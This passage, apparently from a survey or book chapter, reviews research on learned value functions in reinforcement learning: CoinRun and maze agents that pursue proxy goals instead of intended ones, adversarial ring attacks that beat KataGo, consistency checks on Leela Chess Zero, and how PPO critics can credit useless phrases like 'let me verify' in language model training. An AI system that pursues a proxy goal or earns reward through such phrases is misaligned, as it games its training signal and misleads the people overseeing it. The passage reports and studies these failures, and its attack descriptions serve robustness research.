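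Collecting keys had become an implicit subgoal for the agent. A key helps to earn the reward as long as a chest is left to open. Langosco and colleagues suggest that the agent may have learned to value keys partly because it came across them more often than rewards.

### What the critic valued

Langosco and colleagues tested what the CoinRun agent's critic valued by giving it 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a visible coin. The critic assigned much higher values near the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. Attribution also showed that the end wall influenced the value at least as much as the coin did.

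Langosco and colleagues then made the end wall passable. The critic's estimate peaked just before the wall, so a policy seeking the states the critic valued most would have stopped there, but the agent went through the wall all 114 times it got there. They conclude that the policy had learned to move right, while the critic had learned to value being at the wall.

Training levels ended at the wall, so neither network was trained on the space beyond it. The policy may have followed the critic closely throughout training and still differed from it in this test. But the test shows that a critic's values can be a poor guide to what the policy will do in a new situation.

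### 108 agents and 276 pairs of objects

Brown and Young studied more systematically which features an agent learns to pursue and how earlier training affects this. Their agents moved through 8-by-8 mazes to reach an object that was black, red or blue and shaped like a cross, diamond, plus or ring. They received a reward of 1 for reaching it and −0.1 for every other step. An agent trained to reach a red cross could succeed by pursuing red objects, crosses, or both.

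Brown and Young trained one agent on each of the 12 objects for 3 million steps. They then made eight copies of each agent and trained each copy for another 3 million steps on a different red or black object. This gave 96 more agents, for a total of 108. They left out blue objects in the second stage because red and blue each occupy one colour channel of the image, so the results would have been equivalent.

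To test an agent, they put two objects in a maze and recorded which one it reached first, or whether it reached neither within 200 steps. They added a new colour, green, and two new shapes, a circle and a hollow diamond, which made 24 objects and 276 possible pairs. Each agent faced each pair in 100 mazes.

The 108 agents had never had to choose between two objects, so their choices could have been erratic. To check, Brown and Young gave each object a single score for each agent, using the formula for chess ratings:

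P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(V_A − V_B)/400))

V_A and V_B are the scores of the two objects. If A's score is 100 points higher, the agent should choose it 64 per cent of the time. No set of scores can fit an agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

Brown and Young fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict which object the agent preferred in the rest. Excluding pairs that were nearly tied, the predictions were correct 89.73 per cent of the time, averaged over nearly 300 agents, including 190 that trained with a second, worthless object in the maze. An agent's choices were therefore mostly consistent, even between objects it had never seen in training.

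### Strong features, old values and new ones

Brown and Young measured how much an agent valued a feature by averaging the scores of all the objects that had it. Shapes generally had more influence than colours. The cross had the most influence and black, also the colour of the maze walls, had the least. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects, while one trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and only weakly preferred diamonds.

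Brown and Young note that earlier research had found image networks of this type to favour shape over colour. But Langosco and colleagues' agent preferred the yellow gem to the red line, so the preference for shape does not always hold. The feature an agent adopts seems to depend on the particular shapes and colours, and on how easily the network can tell them apart.

Values from the first stage of training often persisted through the second. One agent, trained first on a blue diamond and then on a red cross, still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds, although neither had earned it any reward for 3 million steps. The second-stage mazes contained no blue diamonds, so preferring them never reduced the agent's reward.

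An existing value could also prevent a new one from forming. An agent trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross. The first agent instead came to value red more. It already went to red things, so it could earn the new reward without learning much about crosses. The training curves support this explanation. Reward usually dropped when the goal changed, but in some cases it did not when the new goal had a feature the agent already pursued. The effect resembles blocking and gradient starvation, described earlier.

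When two goals shared a feature, swapping their order could change what the agent ended up valuing. Brown and Young saw no strong effect of order when the goals had nothing in common.

### A model of how the preferences form

Brown and Young then built a model that predicts an agent's choices from its training history alone. They call the method latent policy gradients because it simulates how training changes a few hidden, or latent, quantities instead of the network's millions of weights.

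In the model, an object's value v is the value of its colour plus the value of its shape. If there is only one object in the maze, the agent reaches it with probability

P = eᵛ / (1 + eᵛ)

A single object worth 0 has an even chance of being reached. With two objects a and b, the chance of reaching a is e^(v_a) / (1 + e^(v_a) + e^(v_b)), where the 1 stands for reaching neither.

The model then simulates training by repeatedly making small changes that increase

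J = P + τh(P), where h(P) = −P log P − (1 − P) log(1 − P)

The first term favours reaching the goal. The second is largest when P is one half, so it keeps the agent from becoming completely certain. The constant τ determines how much this matters. Differentiating J with respect to the goal's value gives

dJ/dv = (1 − τv) P(1 − P)

This is positive while v is below 1/τ, so the goal's value rises to 1/τ and stops there. Brown and Young's best fit has τ = 0.698, which gives a final value of about 1.43. At that value, the agent reaches the goal 81 per cent of the time.

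It remains to divide this increase between the colour and the shape. For this, the model uses a table of numbers, K, with one entry for each pair of features. The entry for a feature paired with itself indicates how easily it gains value. The entry for two different features indicates how much training on one raises or lowers the value of the other. For two objects x and g, let K(x, g) be the sum of the entries that pair a feature of x with a feature of g. If training on goal g continues until its value reaches 1/τ, the value of any object x changes by

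Δv(x) = [1/τ − v(g)] × K(x, g) / K(g, g)

The expression in square brackets is how much value the goal still lacks. It is the same for every feature, like the error in the Rescorla-Wagner rule. If the agent already values the goal enough, the expression is zero and no feature's value changes.

In the fitted table, the entries for red, diamond and cross paired with themselves are 4.5, 3.5 and 8.9. The mixed entries are 0.35 for red and diamond, −0.41 for red and cross, and −0.79 for diamond and cross. For simplicity, suppose all values start at zero, although the fitted starting value is slightly negative.

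Training on a red diamond then gives red a value of 0.80 and diamond 0.63, and lowers cross to −0.20. When training switches to a red cross, that object already has a value of 0.80 − 0.20 = 0.60. Only 0.83 of the full 1.43 remains to be gained, and about two thirds of that goes to the cross. The same calculation gives the other rows of this table:

| Training | Value of red | Value of cross | Value of diamond |
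|---|---|---|---|
| Red diamond only | 0.80 | −0.20 | 0.63 |
| Red cross only | 0.47 | 0.97 | −0.05 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.07 | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.03 | 0.82 | 0.40 |

The third row shows both effects. The diamond keeps nearly all its value through the second stage, while the cross ends at 0.36 instead of 0.97. In the fourth row the cross came first, so its value is more than twice as high.

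The full model has 57 adjustable numbers, which Brown and Young fitted to all their agents together. They measured its error by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when the predicted and observed probabilities are identical. The error was 0.151, compared with 0.368 for assuming that every outcome is equally likely. The lowest error possible for any model that adds up feature values is 0.125, which comes from fitting a separate set of values to each agent's observed choices. The full model therefore achieves nearly 90 per cent of the possible improvement.

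The model also predicted the choices of agents trained in two stages when it had been fitted only to agents trained in one. Its error was 0.185, about half that of a uniform guess.

Brown and Young compared this model with two simpler versions. One used only the last stage of training and had an error of 0.204, so earlier training clearly matters. The other ignored the order of the stages and had an error of 0.153, almost as low as the full model's. Order can make a large difference to a particular pair of goals, but it explains little of the variation across all the agents.

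### Choices and value outputs

The values in this study are scores inferred from the agents' choices. Each agent also had a critic, but Brown and Young did not examine its output. As the passable wall in CoinRun showed, a critic may value something different from what the policy pursues. The study is therefore direct evidence about implicit subgoals in behaviour and only indirect evidence about learned value functions.

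The outputs of a learned function can also be badly wrong without changing behaviour much. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) trained a network to predict the reward in a small grid, where an agent received 1 for covering a goal block. The network learned to predict 1 whenever no goal block was visible, so it predicted nearly 1 even when they removed the block altogether.

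Michaud and colleagues then used this network as the reward in a grid with two goal blocks. Covering one block left the other visible, so the network gave about 0 for success, and it gave slightly negative values otherwise. An agent trained on these rewards still did almost as well as one trained on the true rewards, because reaching a goal scored higher than not reaching one. The researchers point out that the same function would fail badly if the grid contained an object that removed all the goal blocks, since the agent would have a reason to seek it out.

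They also found that small details can determine which cue a network uses. In the Atari game Seaquest, the displayed score changes at the moment the player earns a point, and their reward network relied mostly on the score display. In Breakout, the display changes one step later, too late to help with the prediction, and the network relied mostly on the ball.

### When accurate values need irrelevant details

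In these experiments, either the researchers planted the misleading cue or the game happened to contain one. Raileanu and Fergus (2021) argue in *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* that learning to predict value can itself push a network towards misleading cues.

Their example comes from Ninja, a game in which the goal is always somewhere to the right. Two levels begin with essentially the same scene, except that the background is black in one and blue in the other. A trained agent finishes the first in 24 steps and the second in 50. The correct action at the start is the same in both, but the values differ because later rewards count for less. With a reward of 10 and a discount factor of 0.99, for example, the starting positions are worth about 7.9 and 6.1.

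The opening scene doesn't show how long the level is, so a network can predict these values accurately only by recognising the level, which it can do from the background colour. "Black background" is therefore a useful feature for the value function in training, although it doesn't help the agent finish sooner. If the policy and the value function share most of their layers, as they often do, the policy may also come to depend on the background and choose bad actions on levels with new backgrounds.

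Training two separate networks does not solve this alone. Raileanu and Fergus note that the policy then learns poorly even on its training levels, because its own training signal is sparse and noisy and it normally benefits from features the value function learns. They therefore kept the networks separate but also trained the policy network to predict each action's advantage, which is how much better the action is than what the policy does on average.

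Advantages depend much less on the length of the level than values do. In the Ninja example, wasting one step lowers the value by about 0.08 on the short level and 0.06 on the long one, a difference of 0.02, while the values differ by 1.8. Much of the error common to all actions cancels out, as it did when TD-Gammon compared similar backgammon positions.

Raileanu and Fergus also made it harder for the policy network to represent how much of a level remained. They trained a second network to tell which of two scenes from the same level came first, and trained the policy network to produce features that made the second network fail. The combined method did better than any earlier method on new levels of Procgen, a set of 16 games that includes CoinRun and Ninja.

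One might expect more training levels to discourage memorisation. Moon, Lee and Song (2022), in *Rethinking Value Function Learning for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, found signs of the opposite in value networks. They measured whether learning about one state helps with another, a property called stiffness:

stiffness(s, s′) = g(s) · g(s′) / (|g(s)| |g(s′)|)

Here g(s) is the gradient of the value error at state s, which determines how training on that state changes the network. A stiffness near 1 means that correcting one state also helps to correct the other, while a negative stiffness means that it makes the other worse. Moon and colleagues increased the number of training levels to 200 but kept the total amount of play the same, so each level provided less experience. The average stiffness fell as they added levels, and they concluded that the network was memorising individual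 states. Stiffness measures memorisation only indirectly, but attempts to reduce memorisation also improved performance.

One such attempt penalised large value estimates, and another lowered the discount factor from 0.999 to 0.995. Both improved average performance on training levels and new ones, but also kept the estimates from reaching their true values later in training. Moon and colleagues therefore updated the value function less often than the policy and used more data for each update. The estimates started out too low and later reached the true values.

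This method worked well with a single network for the policy and the value function, which is evidence against the idea that sharing layers is the main problem. Sharing may hurt mainly when the value function has memorised its training levels. In either case, the experiments show that a value function that is more accurate on the training levels can produce a worse policy on new ones.

### A clock in Pong

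In *Disentangling Recognition and Decision Regrets in Image-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Hüyük, Koblitz and colleagues (2024) added a bar that counted frames to the top of the screen in Pong. They used a version of the game with no randomness, so the same actions always led to the same result, and they ended each game after the first point. An agent could therefore win by memorising which action to take at each reading of the counter, without using the ball's position.

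In the test, a random number of frames passed at the start without advancing the counter, so its readings no longer matched the game. The experiment also added pictures that showed the state of the game in another form, and a second test changed their style. Four agents each saw a different part of the screen. The table shows how far each agent fell short of the best achievable result, on a scale where 1 is the largest possible loss.

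| What the agent could see | Loss in training | Loss when the counter was out of step | Loss with new pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.001 | 0.655 | 0.699 |
| Everything except the counter | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.642 |
| Only the game itself | 0.006 | 0.001 | 0.006 |
| Only the counter | 0.023 | 0.954 | 0.023 |

The first two agents differed only in whether they could see the counter. The one that could see it did much worse when the counter was out of sync, although the ball and paddles were visible.

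Hüyük and colleagues then kept the part of each network that processes the image and retrained only the part that chooses the action, using the new conditions. For the agent that had seen everything, this removed almost all of the 0.655 loss. Its network still represented the information it needed from the game but had not learned to rely on it. For the agent that had seen only the counter, retraining removed 0.217 of the 0.954 loss. These figures measure how well the agents played, not what their value estimates depended on.

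In a similar test, the colour of a door and its key revealed where the door was. An agent trained with these colours had a loss of 0.911 when both objects were grey. Hüyük and colleagues tried to prevent this reliance on colour by giving the network fewer internal channels, so that it had less room to represent irrelevant details. The network instead relied more on the door colour, and overall performance did not improve.

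### From small worlds to larger systems

In small environments, researchers can change one cue and hold everything else fixed. If an agent that has always found the coin runs past it after the coin is moved, the change in position must be the reason. Langosco and colleagues saw the same behaviour when they repeated training with different random starting weights. Their experiments show that an agent can receive a correct reward and behave skilfully in training without learning the intended goal.

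The effects probably won't be equally strong in large language models. Brown and Young used one type of network and one training method, and trained each agent only once. Their network had 4.8 million weights and started from random values, whereas developers of large language models train far larger networks in several stages, beginning with enormous amounts of text. Brown and Young chose two-stage training with such systems in mind, but it remains to be tested whether early values persist or block new ones in the same way in language models.

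Some research suggests that much longer training might weaken the influence of salient features and earlier values. A more basic difference from larger systems is that the researchers in these experiments knew the misleading cue in advance and could separate it from the goal. In a larger system, many cues may accompany success at once, and nobody has a complete list of them.

### Training on levels where the agent falls short

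A remedy that doesn't need such a list would be more useful. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) tested one that concentrates training on levels where the agent's regret is high. Regret is the difference between the best possible result on a level and the agent's own result.

Suppose a mouse gets a reward of 1 for finding cheese, and the cheese is in the corner in 99 per cent of training levels. A mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.01 on average, so ordinary training that gets within 0.01 of the best possible average may stop at this behaviour. But an opponent that picks the levels with the highest regret will pick those with the cheese elsewhere, where the mouse's loss may be close to 1.

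The opponent has to choose levels with high regret rather than low scores. A level that nobody can solve always has a low score, but it has no regret because the agent could not have done better.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that ordinary training can settle on the wrong goal when levels that distinguish it from the right one are rare enough. They also prove that a policy within a small ε of the lowest achievable worst-case regret is within ε of the best possible average result on any mixture of the available levels. Real training methods only approximate this ideal.

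Experiments in three small mazes tested the idea by varying the share of training levels that separated the cue from the goal, from 0.001 to 10 per cent. When the cheese was usually in the corner, agents given ordinary training still learned the wrong goal until the cheese was elsewhere in about 10 per cent of levels. When the cheese was usually on a dish, 1 per cent was enough. Much longer training on the dish task helped only slightly. The 2 per cent that worked in CoinRun therefore does not apply to every task.

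All the regret-based methods learned the right goal in the corner task when 1 per cent of levels were separating levels. The most advanced method also created new levels by making small changes to difficult ones. When it could calculate the best possible result on each level exactly, it worked in all three mazes, even when 0.001 per cent of levels were separating levels.

The best possible result is usually unknown, so the method has to estimate it from the agent's best result so far. This worked badly in a version of the keys and chests task. The test levels had few chests, so the agent rarely achieved a high score by chance. The method therefore underestimated how much better the agent could do, and the method's most flexible version did worse than ordinary training on this task.

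The remedy also works only if the reward is correct on the rare levels that matter most and training can reach them. If none of the original levels separate the cue from the goal, choosing among them more carefully cannot help. Abdel Sadek and colleagues found that the method that modifies levels could still prevent the failure in that case, provided it could create levels that did separate them.

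## Attacks and consistency tests on game networks

Researchers can look for positions that a finished network misjudges, instead of creating difficult levels during training. They have found that even programs that play far better than any person misjudge some simple positions.

### The ring attack on KataGo

In Go, players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and each tries to control more of the board. The empty points next to a group of connected stones are its liberties. A player who fills a group's last liberty captures the whole group.

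An eye is an empty point that a group encloses. The opponent may play there only if the move captures something, so to capture a group with one eye, the opponent fills the outside liberties first and the eye last. A group with two separate eyes is alive, because the opponent can never fill both. A surrounded group that cannot make two eyes is dead, even if it stays on the board for the rest of the game. To evaluate a position, a program therefore has to judge which groups will live.

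Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a network to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. The attacker played against fixed copies of KataGo and used KataGo's network to predict its replies. It first played early, weak versions, then the latest version, which was given more and more search.

The first attacker won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind under the computer scoring rules it was set to use. After its last move, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at over 99.5 per cent, but it won only 3 of 250 games. A rule against early passing stopped this attack completely, so Wang and colleagues trained another attacker against the protected version.

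The new attacker first places a small group that looks dead. KataGo surrounds it with a closed ring of stones, which the attacker then slowly surrounds from the outside. KataGo could save the ring by capturing the small group inside, which would be easy even for a beginner, but it plays elsewhere until the attacker captures the whole ring. For most of the game, KataGo's value network typically puts KataGo's chance of winning at over 99 per cent, and the estimate often collapses only one move before the capture.

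KataGo's search is measured in visits, each of which follows one line of play and evaluates a position. The attacker won all 1,000 games against KataGo without search. It also won 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games at 4,096 visits per move, a level at which Wang and colleagues estimate KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. At 10 million visits per move, which can take over an hour on a good home computer, the attacker still won 72 per cent of 50 games.

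The attacker ranked at about the level of a novice on a public Go server, and one of the paper's authors, a novice, beat it. Another author, a Go expert, studied its games and then used the attack without help from a computer. He won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program available on that server, and also won after giving it a nine-stone head start. He beat both KataGo and another program, Leela Zero, at 100,000 visits. People can therefore learn the attack as a general pattern, rather than a particular sequence of moves, and use it against different programs.

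### Why search does not find the danger

Wang and colleagues examined KataGo's last chance to win in each of ten games it had lost. It had chosen the wrong move in all ten with 1,600 visits. With 500,000 visits, it preferred a correct move in eight. But in five positions from games it had lost at a million visits, it still chose a losing move with a billion.

The attacker had adapted to the search. In its wins against KataGo at 10 million visits, the last chance to save the ring came an average of 8.4 moves before the capture, compared with 6.4 in its wins against a weaker search. A search that stops before the capture has to rely on the value network's incorrect evaluation of the ring.

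Saturation probably makes this worse, because it leaves KataGo little reason to choose the move that saves the ring. *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* describes programs responding to the attack with small, slack moves elsewhere, like those AlphaGo played when far ahead. Wang and colleagues saw an early version of KataGo resist a related attack better than the latest version. The early version did not seem to detect the danger, but it played more defensive moves when ahead, and some happened to save the group.

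### Competing explanations

KataGo's creator, David Wu, suggested that the network had learned a shortcut for judging groups. KataGo uses a convolutional network, in which each layer updates a point on the board from the points around it. Such a network can count a group's liberties by passing information from stone to stone. The information stops at the ends of a group that branches like a tree, but it can circle a ring-shaped group, and the network may then count the same liberties again.

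A commenter on *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* argued that the network probably overcounts eyes rather than liberties. A group with two eyes cannot be captured, so if the network counts a ring's single eye twice, it would have learned to treat the ring as completely safe. This would explain why its estimates are so confident.

Wang and colleagues tested whether the ring itself affects KataGo's evaluation. They took a position from a real game and broke the ring by changing the colour of one stone. This changed the score by at most one point and did not affect which groups were alive or which moves were best. Many versions of KataGo nevertheless evaluated the two positions very differently. Two sets of activations in layer 26 also differed strongly, and training KataGo on ring positions changed the same activations. A similar small change had no such effect on these activations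 when the ring was already broken. The test shows that the network responds to rings, but not that it counts anything twice. The researchers also did not alter these activations to see whether that would correct the value.

The shortcut could survive because rings are rare. In the discussion *Go has been un-solved*, Wu estimated that simple counting would work in more than 99.9 per cent of cases, so training would put little pressure on the network to learn a better method. He was more than 70 per cent confident that the type of network and the shortage of examples were the main causes. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) suggests a similar cause for another error, in which a network badly misjudged positions involving a rare tactic. A player using this tactic lets the opponent capture some stones to capture others in return.

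Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested whether the weakness depends on convolutional networks. They trained a Go program with a vision transformer, which can combine information from distant parts of the board directly. By their estimate, it reached the level of top human players with 32,768 visits. After further training, the ring attacker beat it in 78 per cent of games at 65,536 visits. The original attacker, trained only against KataGo, won 2.5 per cent of games against it at 512 visits. The weakness therefore does not require convolution, although a much deeper transformer might avoid it.

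Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely remaining cause, because neither side exploits a mistake that both make. They did not test this by training a comparably strong program without self-play. The explanations are also compatible, since the shortcut describes what the network computes, while rare examples and self-play would explain why training did not correct it.

In either case, the network may be right about how much a living group is worth but wrong about which groups are alive. It would then be using a feature something like "appears to have enough eyes or liberties", which almost always goes with being alive in self-play, but an attacker can create positions where the two differ.

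### Three attempts at a defence

In December 2022, Wu began starting 0.08 per cent of KataGo's self-play games from positions with rings, and later raised the share to a few tenths of a per cent. By May 2023, the original attacker lost all 400 games against a version that used search. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further, and it used a slightly different ring to win 47 per cent of games at 4,096 visits.

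Tseng and colleagues repeated this test on newer versions. They also spent nine rounds alternating between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. In each round, KataGo played 18 per cent of its games against the latest attacker. Their third defence was the vision transformer.

| Program attacked | Visits per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97% |
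| KataGo 2022, no defence | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo May 2023, trained on rings | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo December 2023, trained on rings | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo December 2023, trained on rings | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo May 2024, trained on rings | 4,096 | 75% |
| KataGo May 2024, trained on rings | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 4,096 | 59% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
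| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The attackers had different amounts of training, so the higher figures for 2024 do not mean that KataGo had become easier to beat. But each defence failed against a newly trained attacker. Training the attacker that beat the May 2024 version took only 9 per cent as much computation as training KataGo.

The nine-round version lost only a few per cent of its games to the attackers it had trained against. To a person, the later rings hardly differ from the earlier ones and are just as easy to defend against. The network had evidently learned about particular kinds of ring rather than rings in general. The defence also weakened the network's play, as the undefended 2022 version beat the nine-round version in 66 per cent of games when both used 4,096 visits.

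Tseng and colleagues also found an attack that doesn't use a ring. KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, then can't capture back because a rule forbids repeating an earlier position. The mistake is strange because the network's input marks the moves this rule forbids. The attack won 91 per cent of games against KataGo's December 2023 version at 512 visits, but it worked less well with more search. According to *Adversarial policies in Go*, the attack requires more precision as KataGo searches more, and people find it difficult to learn.

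In a discussion of *Beyond the Board*, a commenter suggested that this attack and another in the study might work much like the horizon effect, by delaying the disaster beyond what the network could foresee. Wu replied that the other attack and the one on the transformer still used rings.

The problem seems to persist. Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI* lists circular groups among the things Go programs still struggle with. The newest KataGo version that Tseng and colleagues attacked is from May 2024, so their results do not show how often an attacker would beat the current networks.

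### Stones that should not matter

The ring attacker has to reach its positions through legal play. In *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) instead edited positions from existing games. They added one or two stones that should make no difference, in territory that already belonged to one of the players.

To check that the stones were harmless, they used a strong version of KataGo with 800 simulated lines of play as an examiner. Let V be the examiner's estimate of the winning chance and v the estimate of the network under test, with s the original position and s′ the edited one. An attack on the value network succeeded if

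|V(s) − V(s′)| ≤ 0.1 and |v(s′) − V(s′)| ≥ 0.5

The tested network also had to be roughly right about the original position. In a second type of attack, the added stones had to make the program choose a move that lowered its winning chance by at least 0.5.

Lan and colleagues tested four Go programs running without search. By adding up to two stones, they found a position to which the program gave a badly wrong value in 98 to 100 per cent of games, and one where it chose a losing move in 92 to 97 per cent. Each game offered about 600,000 edited positions, and one failure was enough for the game to count, so these percentages are not error rates for typical positions.

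More search made KataGo harder to attack. In 19 games that AlphaGo Zero had played against itself, the success rate of the attack on KataGo's values fell from 100 per cent without search to 58 per cent with 50 simulations, and that of the attack on its moves fell from 100 to 68 per cent. But a little search could make KataGo easier to attack. With one added stone, the attack on moves succeeded in 84 per cent of games without search and in all of them with five simulations.

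The examiner could share the tested program's mistakes, so Lan and colleagues showed 100 examples to three amateur players. In 90 per cent of cases, the players quickly agreed that the added stones were meaningless, and they agreed on the rest after discussion. They could recognise every losing move made by networks playing without search, but only 70 per cent of those made by programs that used search.

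The networks failed partly because they relied too much on the most recent move. In a normal game, the last move often shows where the next one is needed, but a meaningless stone breaks this connection. Lan and colleagues tried averaging KataGo's move preferences over two versions of the game record, each with a different move listed last. Without search, this reduced the attack's success rate from 84 to 58 per cent with one added stone, and from 100 to 89 per cent with two. Reliance on the last move therefore explains some of the failures, but not most.

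Wang and colleagues object that the edited game record makes it look as if KataGo had just chosen a bad move it would not normally choose. An attacker who could choose KataGo's moves would also have easier ways to win. Lan and colleagues acknowledge that they could not steer a program into the positions they found. Their test is therefore good evidence that the networks depend on irrelevant details, but weak evidence that an opponent could exploit that dependence.

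### Chess positions that must have equal values

Both of these tests depend on somebody knowing which evaluation is wrong. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, avoided this by comparing positions whose values must be equal. If a program gives them the values a and b, and their true value is x, then

|a − x| + |b − x| ≥ |a − b|

If a program gives different values to two positions that should have equal value, at least one of those values must be wrong by at least half the difference. A person can detect the error without knowing which position the program misjudged.

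Fluri and colleagues checked the consistency of Leela Chess Zero's evaluations in four ways. They swapped the two sides' positions, compared evaluations before and after a player's only legal move, and compared evaluations before and after the move Leela recommended. They also rotated or reflected boards without pawns or castling rights, where the direction of the board makes no difference. On Leela's scale of −1 to 1, a difference of 0.5 equals 25 percentage points in expected score. The table shows how often the differences exceeded three thresholds when Leela searched 400 positions, or nodes.

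| Check | Positions tested | Above 0.05 | Above 0.25 | Above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated or reflected board | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Recommended move | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Only legal move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Sides swapped | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% | below 0.01% |

Large errors were rare, but some were extreme. In a position from a master game, Leela gave Black a 68 per cent chance of winning and recommended a rook move that allowed White to force checkmate. After the move, its estimate fell to zero. In other positions, rotating or reflecting the board changed the estimate by up to 69 percentage points. Since those boards are equivalent under the rules, Leela's evaluation must have depended on something irrelevant, perhaps where pieces usually stand in its training games.

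The recommended-move check resembles Christensen and Korf's condition that a value should stay constant after a best move. Without search, Leela's value changed by more than 0.25 after 11.2 per cent of recommended moves. That share fell to 0.5 per cent with 100 nodes, 0.2 per cent with 400 and 0.03 per cent with 3,200. Search therefore removes most of the large inconsistencies, though each further reduction takes much more computation.

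Fluri and colleagues also compared two versions of Stockfish, one with a neural evaluation and one with hand-written features. The hand-written version was more consistent when given enough extra search to play equally well. Its value changed by more than 0.25 after 1.6 per cent of recommended moves, compared with 5.1 per cent for the neural version. With equal search, the hand-written version's figure rose to 4.4 per cent, and it did much worse on rotated boards. Most of its advantage therefore seems to have come from the extra search.

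A value function can pass these checks and still be wrong. Samuel's count of the squares on the board would pass all four, because the count never changes. KataGo could also misjudge a ring and its mirror image in the same way.

### Rare positions and opponents who look for them

These failures arguably matter little because they almost never happen in ordinary games. People had used KataGo since 2019, but Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited its weaknesses before they did. If a program loses one game in 10,000 because of a particular mistake, fixing it raises the program's score by only 0.01 percentage points, far too little to notice in a normal match.

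But an opponent who knows the mistake can provoke it deliberately. The ring attacker gives KataGo most of the board and sets up the same kind of position game after game. KataGo even helps to build the ring because its value function rates the ring as safe. A program's average playing strength is therefore a poor predictor of how it will do against an opponent who looks for its errors.

Fluri and colleagues also searched for such positions with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly altered and combined the chess positions that had produced the largest inconsistencies. With Leela searching 1,600 nodes, random sampling found differences above 0.5 in 0.05 per cent of rotated or reflected boards, while the genetic algorithm found them in 0.2 to 0.5 per cent of the boards it examined. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a method that looks for situations in which game-playing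 agents fail. Unlike the attack by Wang and colleagues, it does not require training an opponent.

The objection is stronger when nobody can reach the position through play. Lan and colleagues had to add stones by hand, and the genetic algorithm invented boards that might never occur in a game. A program's search can also lead it towards positions it overvalues, because it picks the highest estimate. In the chess tests, however, only about 120 of 400,000 recommended moves changed Leela's value by more than 0.5, so its own play seems to produce such large errors much less often than a deliberate attacker can.

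## Value estimates in language model training

Errors in a language model's value estimates can affect what it learns when it is trained to solve mathematics problems, even though no opponent is searching for those errors. Writing a solution is like playing a game in which the position is the question plus the text so far, and each move adds a token, which is a word or part of a word. A program called a verifier checks the final answer and gives a reward, such as 1 if it is correct and 0 if not. The value of an unfinished solution is the chance that the model will go on to answer correctly.

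### How a critic assigns credit

Proximal policy optimisation, or PPO, trains a critic alongside the language model, which is the policy. The critic is often a copy of the same model with a new output layer that produces a single number, an estimate of the final reward. PPO assigns credit from changes in this estimate:

δₜ = rₜ + V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

Aₜ = δₜ + λδₜ₊₁ + λ²δₜ₊₂ + …

Here δ is the temporal-difference error without discounting, and λ determines how much later changes count, as in KnightCap. A is the token's advantage. Training makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely.

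Suppose the critic raises its estimate by 0.2 whenever the model writes "let me verify", although the phrase does not help, and lowers it again 100 tokens later. The phrase then gets an undeserved credit of 0.2 × (1 − λ¹⁰⁰). When λ is 0.95, a common setting, the credit is 0.199, so the model learns to write the phrase more often. When λ is 1, the credit is zero because the later fall cancels the rise, as in a potential-based bonus. *EVPO* (2026) gives the advantage at λ = 1 as the final reward minus V(sₜ). The critic's errors then make learning noisier but don't bias it towards the phrase.

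A reward model is a network whose output is used as the reward, so its errors become part of the training objective. The critic only predicts that reward. Improving the critic can remove undeserved credit caused by poor predictions, but if the reward model overrates a phrase, even a perfect critic will predict high rewards for it.

### Comparing whole answers

Group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, does without a critic. The model writes several answers to the same question, and the advantage of answer i depends on how its reward Rᵢ compares with the others:

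Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of the rewards) / (standard deviation of the rewards)

If two of eight answers are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct answer gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Every token in an answer receives the same advantage.

GRPO saves a lot of memory by not using a critic. For a language model with 7 billion parameters, the critic and the data needed to train it take up 112 gigabytes, according to *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024). GRPO also avoids the difficulty of training an accurate critic on long solutions.

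But GRPO loses information about individual steps. If an answer contains nine sound steps and a mistake in the tenth, training makes all ten less likely. Training likewise makes any detours and errors in a correct answer more likely. Over many answers, a useless phrase that appears equally often in right and wrong ones gets no credit on average, but this takes far more data than judging the phrase directly. When all eight answers get the same reward, comparing them provides no information.

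### Good predictions but poor rankings

Kazemnejad and colleagues tested whether PPO's critics provide the information that GRPO lacks. A language model can restart from any point in a solution because the position is text. The researchers had the model continue from each step 256 times and used the share of correct answers as the step's true value, much as Abramson and Korf had sampled random games of Othello.

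Explained variance, the standard measure of a critic's accuracy, is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always predicting the average, like the r² used for probes. The critics scored well on it, between 0.7 and 0.9. But when Kazemnejad and colleagues sampled five possible next steps from the same point, the critic of their 7-billion-parameter model picked the best one at a rate close to chance for most of training. Its estimates were within 0.05 of the true value for at most about 65 per cent of steps.

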